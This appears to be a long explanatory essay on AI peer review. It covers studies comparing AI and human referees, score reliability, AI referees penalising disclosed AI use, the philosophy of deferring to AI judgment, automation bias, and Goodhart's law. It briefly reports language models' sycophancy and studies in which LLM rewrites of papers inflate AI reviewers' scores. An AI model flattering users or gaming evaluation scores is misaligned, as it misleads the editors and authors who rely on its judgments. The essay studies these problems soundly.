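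EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that in the tuned condition, the AI review won all 132 pairs that had a consistent winner. In the other two pairs, the judge's choice depended on the order of the reviews. EconoTimes points out that one of the paper's figures seems to show 134 wins out of 134, but this doesn't change the conclusion. The AI reviews also won in every area the judge compared, including theory, methods and communication.

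An AI judge may simply favor AI prose, so King and Worthington tested for this. The AI reviews kept their advantage when the human reviews were in the AI's style and when both reviews were of similar length, as Turner reports. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes another check in which GPT-5.5 could see the manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

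Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs of reviews each, without knowing who or what had written them. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. Treating these as 30 independent judgments gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 95%. The editors therefore clearly preferred the AI reviews, though by a smaller margin than GPT-5.5 did.

The accuracy result is harder to explain away, because good writing can't make a false claim about a paper true. King and Worthington checked claims from the human reviews and the matched-condition AI reviews against the manuscripts. EconoTimes reports that 57 of the 1,039 AI claims were wrong (5.5%), compared with 152 of the 956 human claims (15.9%). A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, so the check mainly caught misreadings and could miss errors about the wider literature.

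Erz (2026) objects in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* that the papers were almost all quantitative. He also objects that a language model produced the categories for comparing reviews, and nobody checked them against categories chosen by people. The second objection hardly affects the main result, since GPT-5.5 made its overall ranking from the two reviews alone. King and Worthington describe their sample as including purely qualitative studies and mathematical models, but if Erz is right about the mix, the results provide little evidence about those kinds of work.

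His more serious objection is that the editors probably weren't specialists in the papers' subjects. They also hadn't read the manuscripts. An editor can see that a criticism is clear and well argued without knowing that it is mistaken. For example, it took an astrophysicist to spot the problem with one of the corrections in Claude's audit of astrophysics papers. Even so, Erz thinks language models are excellent at reviewing papers, and he runs his own drafts through one before showing them to colleagues.

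King and Worthington did not measure whether the papers improved after revision, or what would happen if journals in general switched to AI reviews. Authors might ignore good advice, or waste months on plausible advice that adds little. A randomised trial could test whether papers improve by giving authors one kind of review or the other and asking specialists to compare the revised papers. The effects of a general switch are much harder to study, since they depend on things like whether AI reviewers tend to favour the same kinds of paper.

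Of two other studies that King and Worthington cite, one favored human reviewers and the other favored AI. Human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI preferred those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on five of seven criteria. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the first study compared the points that reviews raised, while the second used editors' ratings of their quality.

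According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), AI reviews cover more of the concerns that human reviewers raise than a single human reviewer does, but most of this advantage disappears after controlling for review length. An author with plenty of time may still welcome the longer list of concerns.

*CMU Paper Reviewer*, which had expert scientists judge each comment in a review separately, reports more modest results than King and Worthington. When whole reviews were compared, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. That is better than it sounds, because an AI exactly as good as each of three human reviewers would come first only a quarter of the time, ignoring ties. The project's own tool had a precision of 95.5%, compared with less than 60% for two other AI tools that wrote at least twice as many comments. The project was testing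 its own product, but a gap that large suggests that authors should care which tool they use.

### Would the same paper get the same score again?

An author can ignore a bad comment in a useful review, but an editor who receives only a score can't separate the sound judgments from the bad ones behind it, so the score has to be dependable.

Researchers at the University of Auckland found in October 2026 that the most consistent model they tested gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of papers. Ten identical scores is a demanding test, so this result is less alarming than it looks. If every paper were equally prone to score changes, a model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would do so in all ten runs for only about 54% of papers.

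Older models were much less consistent. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate 11,513 papers three times, using only their abstracts. The correlation between the rankings from different runs averaged just 0.363. Averaging several runs removes only the random part of the error. On a set of 232 papers, the study averaged up to five runs and compared the model's accept-or-reject verdicts with the real ones. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, stayed at about 0.05 however many runs it averaged. The model was too generous to most papers that deserved rejection, and averaging did not correct this.

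More detailed instructions can also make scores more consistent. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) tested the author's own tool, AIPR, which scores a paper from 0 to 100 by combining ratings for novelty, rigour and three other qualities. AIPR's scores for the same paper typically varied by 0.7 points between runs, compared with 2.8 points when the same model was given a one-paragraph prompt. In the main sample, the middle three fifths of papers all scored between 64 and 71, so a shift of 2.8 points could easily move a paper from one fifth to another. However, the two methods may spread papers out differently, and a tool that gave every paper 65 would be perfectly consistent without distinguishing between them.

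Even a model that gives consistent scores may soon be replaced. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that scores for the same papers shift from one version of a model to the next. A journal that sends papers scoring below 60 for extra scrutiny would have to recheck that threshold after every update.

### Does the score match the committee's decision?

Georgantas then compared AIPR's scores with decisions at ICLR 2026. His sample had 150 rejected papers, 100 accepted as posters and 50 chosen for talks. The conference announced its decisions after the model's training cutoff, so the model can't have memorised them. The scores separated accepted papers from rejected ones with an AUC of 0.82.

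Low scores were the most informative. Reviewers had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest-scoring fifth, compared with 50% of the whole sample. At ICLR's real acceptance rate of 27.4%, about 96% of the lowest fifth would be rejected papers. But that fifth also included two of the 50 papers that the conference had chosen for talks. High scores were less informative. Only 18% of the papers in the top fifth had been rejected, but at the real acceptance rate the share would be more than a third. AIPR might therefore help an editor decide which papers need an early second look, as Georgantas proposes, but it would be a poor way to choose the best ones.

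The simple prompt did nearly as well as AIPR. On a subset of 100 papers scored by the stronger of the two models tested, the prompt's AUC was 0.80 and AIPR's was 0.87, a gap that could be due to chance. AIPR's elaborate instructions made the score much steadier, but it isn't clear that they made it more accurate.

Using the second 2014 NeurIPS committee's decisions to predict the first's gives an AUC of about 0.67. Comparing the AI with this committee favors the AI, because the committee's yes-or-no decisions don't rank the papers it accepted, and because Georgantas's sample contained an unusually large share of outstanding papers. Still, the comparison suggests that an AI score can predict a committee's decision about as well as people can.

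### Six AI referees and the same 150 papers

Leysen and colleagues had six AI models review the same 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. Five were language models, and the sixth, Jev, gives a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text. The models rated papers from 0 to 10 in steps of two, where 6 is a weak accept. The researchers also replaced each paper's statement about how the authors had used AI and left everything else unchanged.

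| AI referee | Average rating | Rated weak accept or higher | Change if an AI agent ran the research | Change if AI did everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 8.43 | 99% | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | 96% | −0.14 (not significant) | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | 99% | −0.09 (not significant) | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | 80% | −0.48 | −0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | 17% | −0.19 | −0.37 |
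| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | 7% | −0.13 (not significant) | −0.45 |

The first two columns of figures are for papers whose authors stated that they had used no AI. The results are for models that gave a rating without first writing a review, and for Jev's most likely rating.

A journal that accepted whatever its AI referee recommended would publish nearly everything with Gemini 3.1 Pro and almost nothing with Haiku. The journal could fix this fairly easily by ranking the papers and accepting the top quarter, but the models also ranked the papers differently, with rank correlations from 0.15 to 0.66. Some of the low correlations may be due to ties, which were common because there were only six possible ratings and some models gave nearly every paper a high one. The correlation between two human reviewers may be only about 0.5, in which case some pairs of models agreed more than people do and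 others much less. The models ran at a low reasoning effort and might agree more if they thought for longer.

Stating that AI had helped with writing, code or research had no significant effect on the ratings. Three of the six models gave significantly lower ratings when the authors stated that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while they reviewed each step. All six did so when the authors stated that AI had done everything.

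Even penalties that look this small could change many decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI referee chose the top 27.4% of papers, or 41 of the 150. They then changed one accepted paper's statement at a time to say that an agent had run the research. After subtracting the papers that would have dropped out on a second review anyway, they found that the new statement made 13% of the accepted papers lose their places when Jev was the referee, 16% with Argon and 18% with Sonnet.

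The damage also depends on how a conference uses Jev's output. Jev's most likely rating takes only six values, and a slight loss of confidence usually leaves it unchanged. The probability-weighted average of its possible ratings took 111 values and fell for 144 of the 150 papers. Many accepted papers had averages only just above the cut-off, so the same statement pushed 77% of accepted papers below it, compared with 13% when the most likely rating was used.

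Lowering a paper's rating because it discloses AI use may not be bias, since a referee could reasonably worry about research that an AI has run. Most of the AI-written papers in the Carnegie Mellon assessment had integrity defects, so someone forecasting whether a paper is sound might well want to know how its authors used AI. Leysen and colleagues object that their AI referees lowered the ratings without checking any code or data, when doubt should have led them to look more closely. This objection is persuasive when the reviewer has the whole paper to judge. The penalty also gives authors a reason to hide what the AI did. One of the researchers' suggestions would avoid this: a conference could require the disclosure but not show it to the AI referee. Nobody seems to have tested whether human reviewers react similarly to these disclosures.

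### Why agreement with human referees proves little

Developers often test an AI referee by comparing its scores with human ones. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer's scores, for example, match one human reviewer's roughly as closely as a second reviewer's would, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026). Such agreement is weaker evidence of an AI referee's quality than it seems.

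Suppose 30% of the variation in a human reviewer's scores reflects the quality of the paper, 20% reflects tastes that reviewers share, such as a liking for fashionable topics, and 50% is personal opinion. Two reviewers' scores then have a correlation of 0.5, because quality and shared taste together make up half of the variation. Here is how four imaginary AI referees would do.

| What the AI referee's score reflects | Correlation with one human reviewer | Correlation with quality |
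|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Quality plus some random error | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| The same mixture as a human reviewer | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Quality and shared taste, without personal opinion | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The second and third referees agree with humans equally well, but one is an excellent judge of quality and the other is mediocre. The last referee agrees with humans best, so a developer who compared the referees' scores with human ones would pick it, even though it is a worse judge than either of the first two.

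Averaging more human reviewers doesn't solve this, because it cancels out their personal opinions but keeps their shared taste. With enough reviewers, the last referee's correlation with the human average would approach 1, while that of the perfect judge of quality would level off at 0.77. The NeurIPS experiments can't be used to measure the shared taste either, because two committees with the same prejudice will agree.

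Low agreement is hard to interpret for the same reason. The perfect judge's agreement with a single reviewer is only 0.55, which could look like a failure. Agreement is still some evidence, because a score unrelated to expert opinion would need a very good explanation. But stronger evidence has to come from tests that don't depend on reviewers' opinions, such as planted errors and replications. For a paper's importance, there may be no such test for years.

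### Can AI judge research that nobody has done yet?

Funders have to judge a proposal before there are any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices on 60% of 92 pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

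Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept the pairs of proposals where one researcher preferred one proposal by at least two points and was strongly confident. To estimate human performance, they checked each preference against the scores of the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person.

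The human figure describes fairly clear cases. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion and strong confidence raised this to 68%, and requiring a larger gap in scores helped raise it to 77%. A funder's hard choices, however, are often between proposals that experts would score about the same. The figure also measures only agreement, since nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better. All the researchers came from two organisations in the same field, so they may share tastes like those in the example above.

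The models' mistakes give some reason to think they could improve. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues also found that the models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. On the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. Its score also rose with more time to reason, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum.

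Newer models haven't closed the gap with human researchers. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, each model's accuracy is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so a score slightly below 50% could easily be bad luck. Luck is much less likely to explain the gap of more than 25 points between a model near chance and the human researchers.

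## When is it reasonable to defer to an AI referee?

Philosophers have long debated when it is reasonable to defer to the judgment of doctors, scientists and other experts, and much of that debate also applies to machines. Psychologists have found that experts usually do worse when they overrule simple formulas.

### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends the most deferential view, that people who conscientiously judge a source more likely than they are to be right about something should let the source's belief replace their own reasons. She calls this preemption and borrows the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. For example, a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the law against her hurry. *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes a further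 condition, that the reason for adopting the belief must not depend on its content. A reader who defers to a score of 0.3 for the study-plan claim must therefore have been ready to accept 0.8 if the referee had given that score instead.

Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, explains that someone who defers to a source keeps her own reasons and sets them aside only on questions where the source has authority. An editor could defer to a referee about whether a finding will replicate and still use her own judgment about whether the finding matters.

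The main argument for preemption is that always siding with the more reliable judge gives you a better track record than sometimes siding with yourself. Suppose an editor's hunches about replication are right 60% of the time, a referee's verdicts are right 73% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree about 45% of claims. If the editor always sides with the referee, she is right 73% of the time, but if she sides with herself in half of the disagreements, she is right 66.5% of the time. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time, while people choose green about 75% of the time and are right only 62.5% of the time.

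Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that experts are better understood as advisers, like expert witnesses whose testimony a jury weighs with everything else. She gives three replies to the track-record argument. First, Zagzebski allows people to reject an authority who says something outrageous, such as a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, but people can recognise advice as outrageous only by comparing it with what they already know. Second, someone who kept all their own reasons but always let the expert's word outweigh them would have the same track record without preemption. Third, people would do better to follow the expert except when they know the expert is wrong than to follow the expert always.

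*Preemptive Authority* defends preemption by pointing out that some expert judgments that seem outrageous are true, so outrage alone is a poor reason to reject one. This seems right about replication. A low score for a famous experiment will seem absurd to people who teach it, but several famous experiments have failed to replicate.

The arithmetic mostly supports Lackey's view. When the editor and the referee disagree, the referee is right 64% of the time, so an editor who trusts it at its usual rate of 73% is overconfident. But both views lead her to the same yes-or-no answer, because her hunch is too weak to change it. Changing it would take several independent hunches of that quality or one much better piece of evidence. Preemption therefore does little harm when a person knows little, and it spares her from weighing the evidence, which people often do badly.

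### What a verdict is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a referee's verdict should change someone's confidence that a claim will replicate. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that the claim will replicate divided by the chance that it won't. If a referee correctly classifies 73% of the claims that replicate and 73% of those that don't, it gives a favourable verdict to 73% of the first group and 27% of the second. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7. A favourable verdict multiplies the odds by 2.7, and an unfavourable one divides them by 2.7.

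| Probability before any verdict | One favourable verdict | Two independent favourable verdicts | Two favourable verdicts, the second a copy | One unfavourable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

A favourable verdict raises the probability that a claim will replicate to 0.73 only if that probability was 0.5 beforehand. If only one in five claims of its kind replicates, the claim will probably fail to replicate despite the favourable verdict, even though the referee is just as accurate.

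A single accuracy figure can also hide a large difference in how much evidence favourable and unfavourable judgments provide. The replication markets in the pooled data were also right 73% of the time, but prices were favourable for nearly all the findings that replicated and for almost half of those that didn't. The counts imply a likelihood ratio of only about 2.0 in favour of replication after a favourable price, and about 8.8 against it after an unfavourable one. Someone who initially gave a finding a 0.5 probability of replicating should therefore have moved to 0.67 after a favourable price and to 0.10 after an unfavourable one.

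Automated forecasters have mostly been less accurate than this. The median entry in the second round of the Center for Open Science's competition was right 63% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. A favourable verdict from such a forecaster would raise a probability of 0.2 only to 0.30.

### Evidence the referee doesn't have

A more precise account of deference comes from Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, which separates deferring to someone's information from deferring to her judgment. A person who treats a weather forecaster as an expert does both. If P is the person's own probability and P′ is the forecaster's, then for any claim H about the weather

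P(H | the forecaster has P′) = P′(H)

If the forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, so does she. But suppose she has been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives a 5% chance. Adopting the 5% would be silly. She should adopt the probability that the forecaster would have given after learning about the seeding. Elga calls this treating the forecaster as a guru:

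P(H | the forecaster has P′) = P′(H | X)

where X is whatever the person knows and the forecaster doesn't.

An editor who has relevant information that an AI referee lacked can often run it again with that information included. For example, if the referee gave the study-plan claim 0.3 without being told about the two similar experiments that worked, she can add them to its instructions and ask for a new score. However, the referee's record probably comes from tests without such notes, so it may not show how reliable the new score is. A language model may also give too much weight to what a user seems to believe, a tendency known as sycophancy.

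She can also make a rough correction by hand. Suppose each earlier success is twice as likely if the study-plan claim will replicate as if it won't, and the two successes are independent. Together they multiply the odds by four, so 0.3 to 0.7 becomes 1.2 to 0.7, a probability of 0.63. If the referee's probability already reflected these experiments, the correction would count them twice.

Elga thinks it is rarely reasonable to defer completely, even to a guru. If a forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, a sensible listener would conclude that the forecaster had gone mad. People should also have some doubt about their ability to pick good advisers.

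### How an outsider can choose between referees

Elga leaves open how to judge an adviser's competence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, addresses this problem for a novice faced with two experts whose technical dispute she can't follow. The novice can look at how well they argue, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of their competence, what interests they have, and how often they have been right before.

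An AI referee's arguments are a weak guide to its reliability. Goldman allows that quick, smooth replies may indicate mastery of a subject, but warns that skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. Language models write smoothly about nearly everything, including errors that aren't in the paper. Conflicts of interest are easier to check. Goldman cites an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A buyer should be similarly wary of accuracy figures from a referee's developer.

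Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best evidence, although it isn't obvious how she could check one. He answers that a question that takes expertise to answer now may be easy to answer later. Few people could have worked out in 2001 whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it happens. Replications let novices check forecasts in the same way. An editor who knows no psychology can still read that a replication failed and count how often a forecaster predicted such failures.

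Novices are most likely to go wrong when they rely on how many experts agree. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's blind follower agrees either way, so the follower's opinion adds no evidence. Likewise, a second AI referee adds no evidence if it would reproduce the first one's verdict whether or not that verdict was right.

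Two referees built on similar language models will often be only partly independent. Suppose the second copies the first half the time and otherwise judges independently with 73% accuracy. If the first verdict is favourable, the second will be too in 86.5% of cases where the claim replicates and 63.5% of cases where it doesn't. The second favourable verdict then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 and raises the probability that the claim replicates from 0.73 to 0.79, instead of the 0.88 it would reach if the referees were fully independent. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower may provide some evidence by choosing well whom to follow. If an editor tests five referees before adopting one, her choice gives her colleagues some evidence that it is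 reliable, but when she later repeats its verdict on a claim, they still have only one verdict on that claim.

Averaging two referees' probabilities can also be inconsistent with deferring to them. *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* considers someone who would adopt either referee's probability if she heard it alone, and would take a weighted average if the two disagreed. No coherent set of probabilities allows this unless the referees never disagree. Suppose the highest score either referee ever gives is 0.9. If the second sometimes gives less when the first gives 0.9, the average is sometimes below 0.9 and never above it. So when she hears only the first referee's 0.9, her probability should already be lower than 0.9, and she can't adopt his score. An editor with a market price and an AI score therefore needs a record of both on the same claims, to find out how claims turn out when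 the two differ.

### Can a machine be an authority?

Some philosophers doubt that an AI system can be an authority, however accurate it is. The usual definitions assume that an authority has beliefs and intends to communicate them. Rico Hauswald has revised the concept so that AI systems can qualify. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that revising definitions helps much with practical questions such as how to choose between two AI systems that disagree. Bell would treat a machine as if it were a human witness and ask where the comparison holds. A track record is evidence of an AI referee's reliability much as it is of a human's, but a confident tone may mean something quite different.

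Ferrario, Termine and Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that high accuracy doesn't give a machine genuine expertise. They allow it at most a weak authority in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a summary by their colleagues at IBME in Zurich. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori respond to a similar objection by saying that the comparison with human experts was meant to show only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

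Another objection is about responsibility. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) argues that language models can't be authorities if nobody can hold them to account. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) concludes that a machine's output can justify a belief or action only if at least one person accepts responsibility for it. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) argues that opaque AI doesn't fit the standard account of science, in which scientists who can't check one another's work need to trust one another, and such trust is possible only between accountable agents.

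In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that people can be justified in trusting the results of a computer simulation, even though no person could follow its individual steps, if the process that produces the results is reliable. They call this view computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability can come from software tests, checks on whether the results hold when assumptions change, the record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán extends the view from simulations to algorithms generally.

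Reliabilism seems right that we can reasonably believe a reliable source without knowing how it works. Most people who read a thermometer couldn't explain how it works, and a well-tested forecast is still useful if nobody can trace the calculation. But a source is always reliable on some class of cases, and a paper belongs to many classes. The study-plan experiment is a psychology experiment, a study of students, and a finding with a p-value of about 0.007. An AI referee could have a good record on one of these classes and a poor one on another, and examining how it reaches its judgments might help show which class matters.

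Accountability matters more when someone acts on a belief formed from an AI referee's score. A reader may privately lower her confidence in a paper because of the score, but an editor who rejects the paper owes its authors a reason and a way to reply. The anonymous audit of Saez and Zucman showed how hard it is to answer accusations that nobody takes responsibility for.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but argues that the usual objections to preemption apply to them with more force. Users may assume that an AI has already considered whatever they know, and it gives few of the signs of doubt that would warn them about a human expert. Lange proposes that users should defer unless the question lies outside the system's tested domain, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or they have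 reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange calls this a total-evidence view, but in practice it looks more like preemption with four exceptions. That may be a strength, since an editor can follow it without calculating likelihood ratios. But the exceptions would apply often. When the competition's third round moved to a new field, many forecasts became overconfident. AI referees that scored the same conference papers also ranked them very differently. Lange expects few current systems to qualify for deference easily.

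### Formulas against experts

The best evidence for deferring to a machine is much older than language models. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between trained professionals and simple statistical formulas in predicting outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. The formula did about as well as the professionals, or better, in all but one.

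Later reviews mostly agree. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 studies in medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly better in 63, the professionals in eight, and the rest were close to a tie. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) found that when employers combined information about job applicants by formula, the result correlated at 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 when experts combined it by judgment.

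An expert who occasionally overrules a formula may not improve on it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 companies that used a job test. Managers who overruled the test's recommendations more often ended up with workers who left sooner.

Meehl also gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. In Grove and colleagues' review, the few studies that favoured the professionals were mostly ones in which they had information that the formula lacked. But Meehl and his colleagues warned that people think they have found such exceptions far too often.

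Suppose a referee is right about 73 of 100 claims and an editor overrules it on 20 of them. If those 20 are no different from the rest, the referee was right about 14 or 15 of them, and overruling it reduces the total of correct judgments to about 64. If she overrules it only when she has special evidence, and is right about 16 of the 20, the total rises to 85. Overruling therefore improves the total only if she is right more than half the time when she does it. An editor could eventually find out whether she is by recording each such decision and checking it after a replication.

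Meehl's result only partly holds for replication. Simple formulas have roughly tied with researchers at predicting it, since a rule based on one p-value cut-off matched the prediction markets' 73% accuracy. There is little evidence on whether overruling a formula helps, but it suggests not, since trading in the COVID-19 market didn't improve on opening prices based on p-values. Meehl's formulas were also fixed, cheap and easy to inspect, and language models are often none of these. So until an AI referee clearly beats the p-value rule on new claims, his argument supports deferring to the rule at least as strongly as deferring to the referee.

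Broken-leg cases do occur in science. A reader might know that another laboratory has already tried the experiment and failed, that the data are under investigation, or that the planned replication is too small to detect anything. Suppose a failed attempt by another laboratory is five times as likely for a claim that won't replicate as for one that will. Starting from even odds, a favourable verdict and the failed attempt together give odds of 2.7 / 5 that the claim will replicate, or a probability of 0.35. A vague sense that the result is implausible deserves much less weight. In the first psychology markets, giving more weight to people who said they knew the topic made the survey less accurate.

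### How people use automated advice

People make mistakes in both directions with automated advice. Automation bias is following the advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong, or failing to look because the machine raised no alarm. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students with an automated aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

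Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the least experienced and 46% among the most experienced.

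The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and human ones. People who had watched the model perform were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They seemed to forgive a person's errors more easily than a machine's. The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

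Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that ordinary people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters gave it less weight and were less accurate as a result. If journal referees behave the same way, those who know least about a paper's subject may rely too much on an AI referee's score, while specialists may dismiss it too quickly.

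Showing people a machine's verdict and letting them weigh it, which resembles Lackey's advice, doesn't reliably work. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions didn't make radiologists more accurate on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision.

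None of these experiments involved editors judging papers, and the losses may be smaller for people with training and feedback. A sensible precaution is for an editor to write down her own estimate and reasons before she sees the score. She can then identify any relevant information she had that the referee lacked, and a wrong score is less likely to influence her reading.

### Four people with the same score

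Suppose a referee with 73% accuracy on both kinds of claim gives the study-plan finding a favourable verdict.

A specialist in education research knows that two laboratories tried something similar, found nothing and never published, so she puts the chance of replication at 0.2. The referee's verdict should raise her estimate to 0.40, not 0.73, because the referee couldn't have taken those failures into account. If her 0.2 came only from disliking this kind of research, she should start much closer to the base rate.

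A chemist who comes across the paper has no such knowledge. If about half of similar findings replicate, he starts with a probability of 0.5 and ends at 0.73 after weighing the referee's verdict. Deferring would give him the same answer, so he may as well defer. But he should remember that the verdict covers only whether the finding will replicate. Even if it does, the quiet before the exam could have caused the effect.

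The journal's editor has two human reports as well as the AI's score. If one of them is favourable, was written independently and is as accurate as the AI, she can raise her estimate from 0.73 to 0.88. But if the reviewer pasted the paper into the same model and tidied up the answer, her estimate should stay at 0.73. She therefore needs to ask how the reviewers worked before treating their reports as further evidence. She also has to decide whether the paper is interesting enough to publish, and the AI's record on replication doesn't qualify it to judge that.

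Suppose a policymaker is deciding whether to fund a programme that teaches students to write study plans. It costs $1 million and brings $3 million in benefits if the finding behind it is real, which the referee gives a probability of 0.73. Launching the programme now is worth 0.73 × $3 million − $1 million, or $1.19 million on average. If a decisive replication costs $50,000 and causes no harmful delay, running it first and launching only if it succeeds is worth 0.73 × $2 million − $50,000, or $1.41 million. The policymaker can therefore fully accept the referee's probability and still have good reason to wait for the replication. Even a successful replication may not be enough to justify the programme if schools differ from the university where the original study was done.

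### What deference requires

The chemist could defer because the example gave him a referee with a known record. In real life he would first need enough evidence that the referee had been accurate on similar claims. If a referee gets 27 of 37 claims right, its measured accuracy is 73%, but its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 59% to 87%. The likelihood ratio could therefore be as low as 1.4 or as high as 7. Estimating its accuracy to within five percentage points would take about 300 replications, more than the 274 claims in SCORE's whole replication study, and they would all have to come from the kind of research in question.

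Someone would need an AI referee's scores to be calibrated before adopting one as a probability, because a person who has to correct the scores is no longer simply taking the referee's word.

The third condition is that the person deferring has no relevant evidence that the referee lacks and no easy way to get any. People therefore seldom need to defer to checkers. An editor has little reason to defer on a claim she can look up in ten minutes, unless she has a thousand such claims and no staff to check them.

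Finally, authors must have no incentive to fool the referee, or at least no practical way to do it. The SCORE papers predate today's language models, so their authors had no reason to tailor them to an AI referee. A referee's accuracy on those papers is evidence of its accuracy on new ones only if authors keep writing in much the same way.

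## What happens when authors write for the score?

Once editors and funders act on credibility scores, authors have a reason to raise them, and some ways of raising a score don't improve the research. In 2026 several teams found that language models could raise AI reviewers' scores just by rewriting papers. The size of the effect varied a lot with the method, and nobody has shown how authors will respond in the long run.

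### Goodhart's law

Even if AI review scores track quality now, they may stop doing so once authors tailor papers to them. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) raises this concern by applying a point the economist Charles Goodhart made about British monetary policy in 1975. Its usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." "Ceases" is usually too strong, since most measures get worse without becoming useless. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have distinguished four ways in which targeting a measure makes it worse.

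Selection on noise happens even if authors don't adapt to the score. Suppose half of the variation in a score is noise. Papers that score ten points above average are then only about five points better than average, because an editor who picks the highest scores also picks papers whose scores were raised by noise.

A measure can also become unreliable at extreme values. A forecaster trained on laboratory experiments with 50 to 500 participants might give its highest score to a study of two million government records, where a small p-value means much less.

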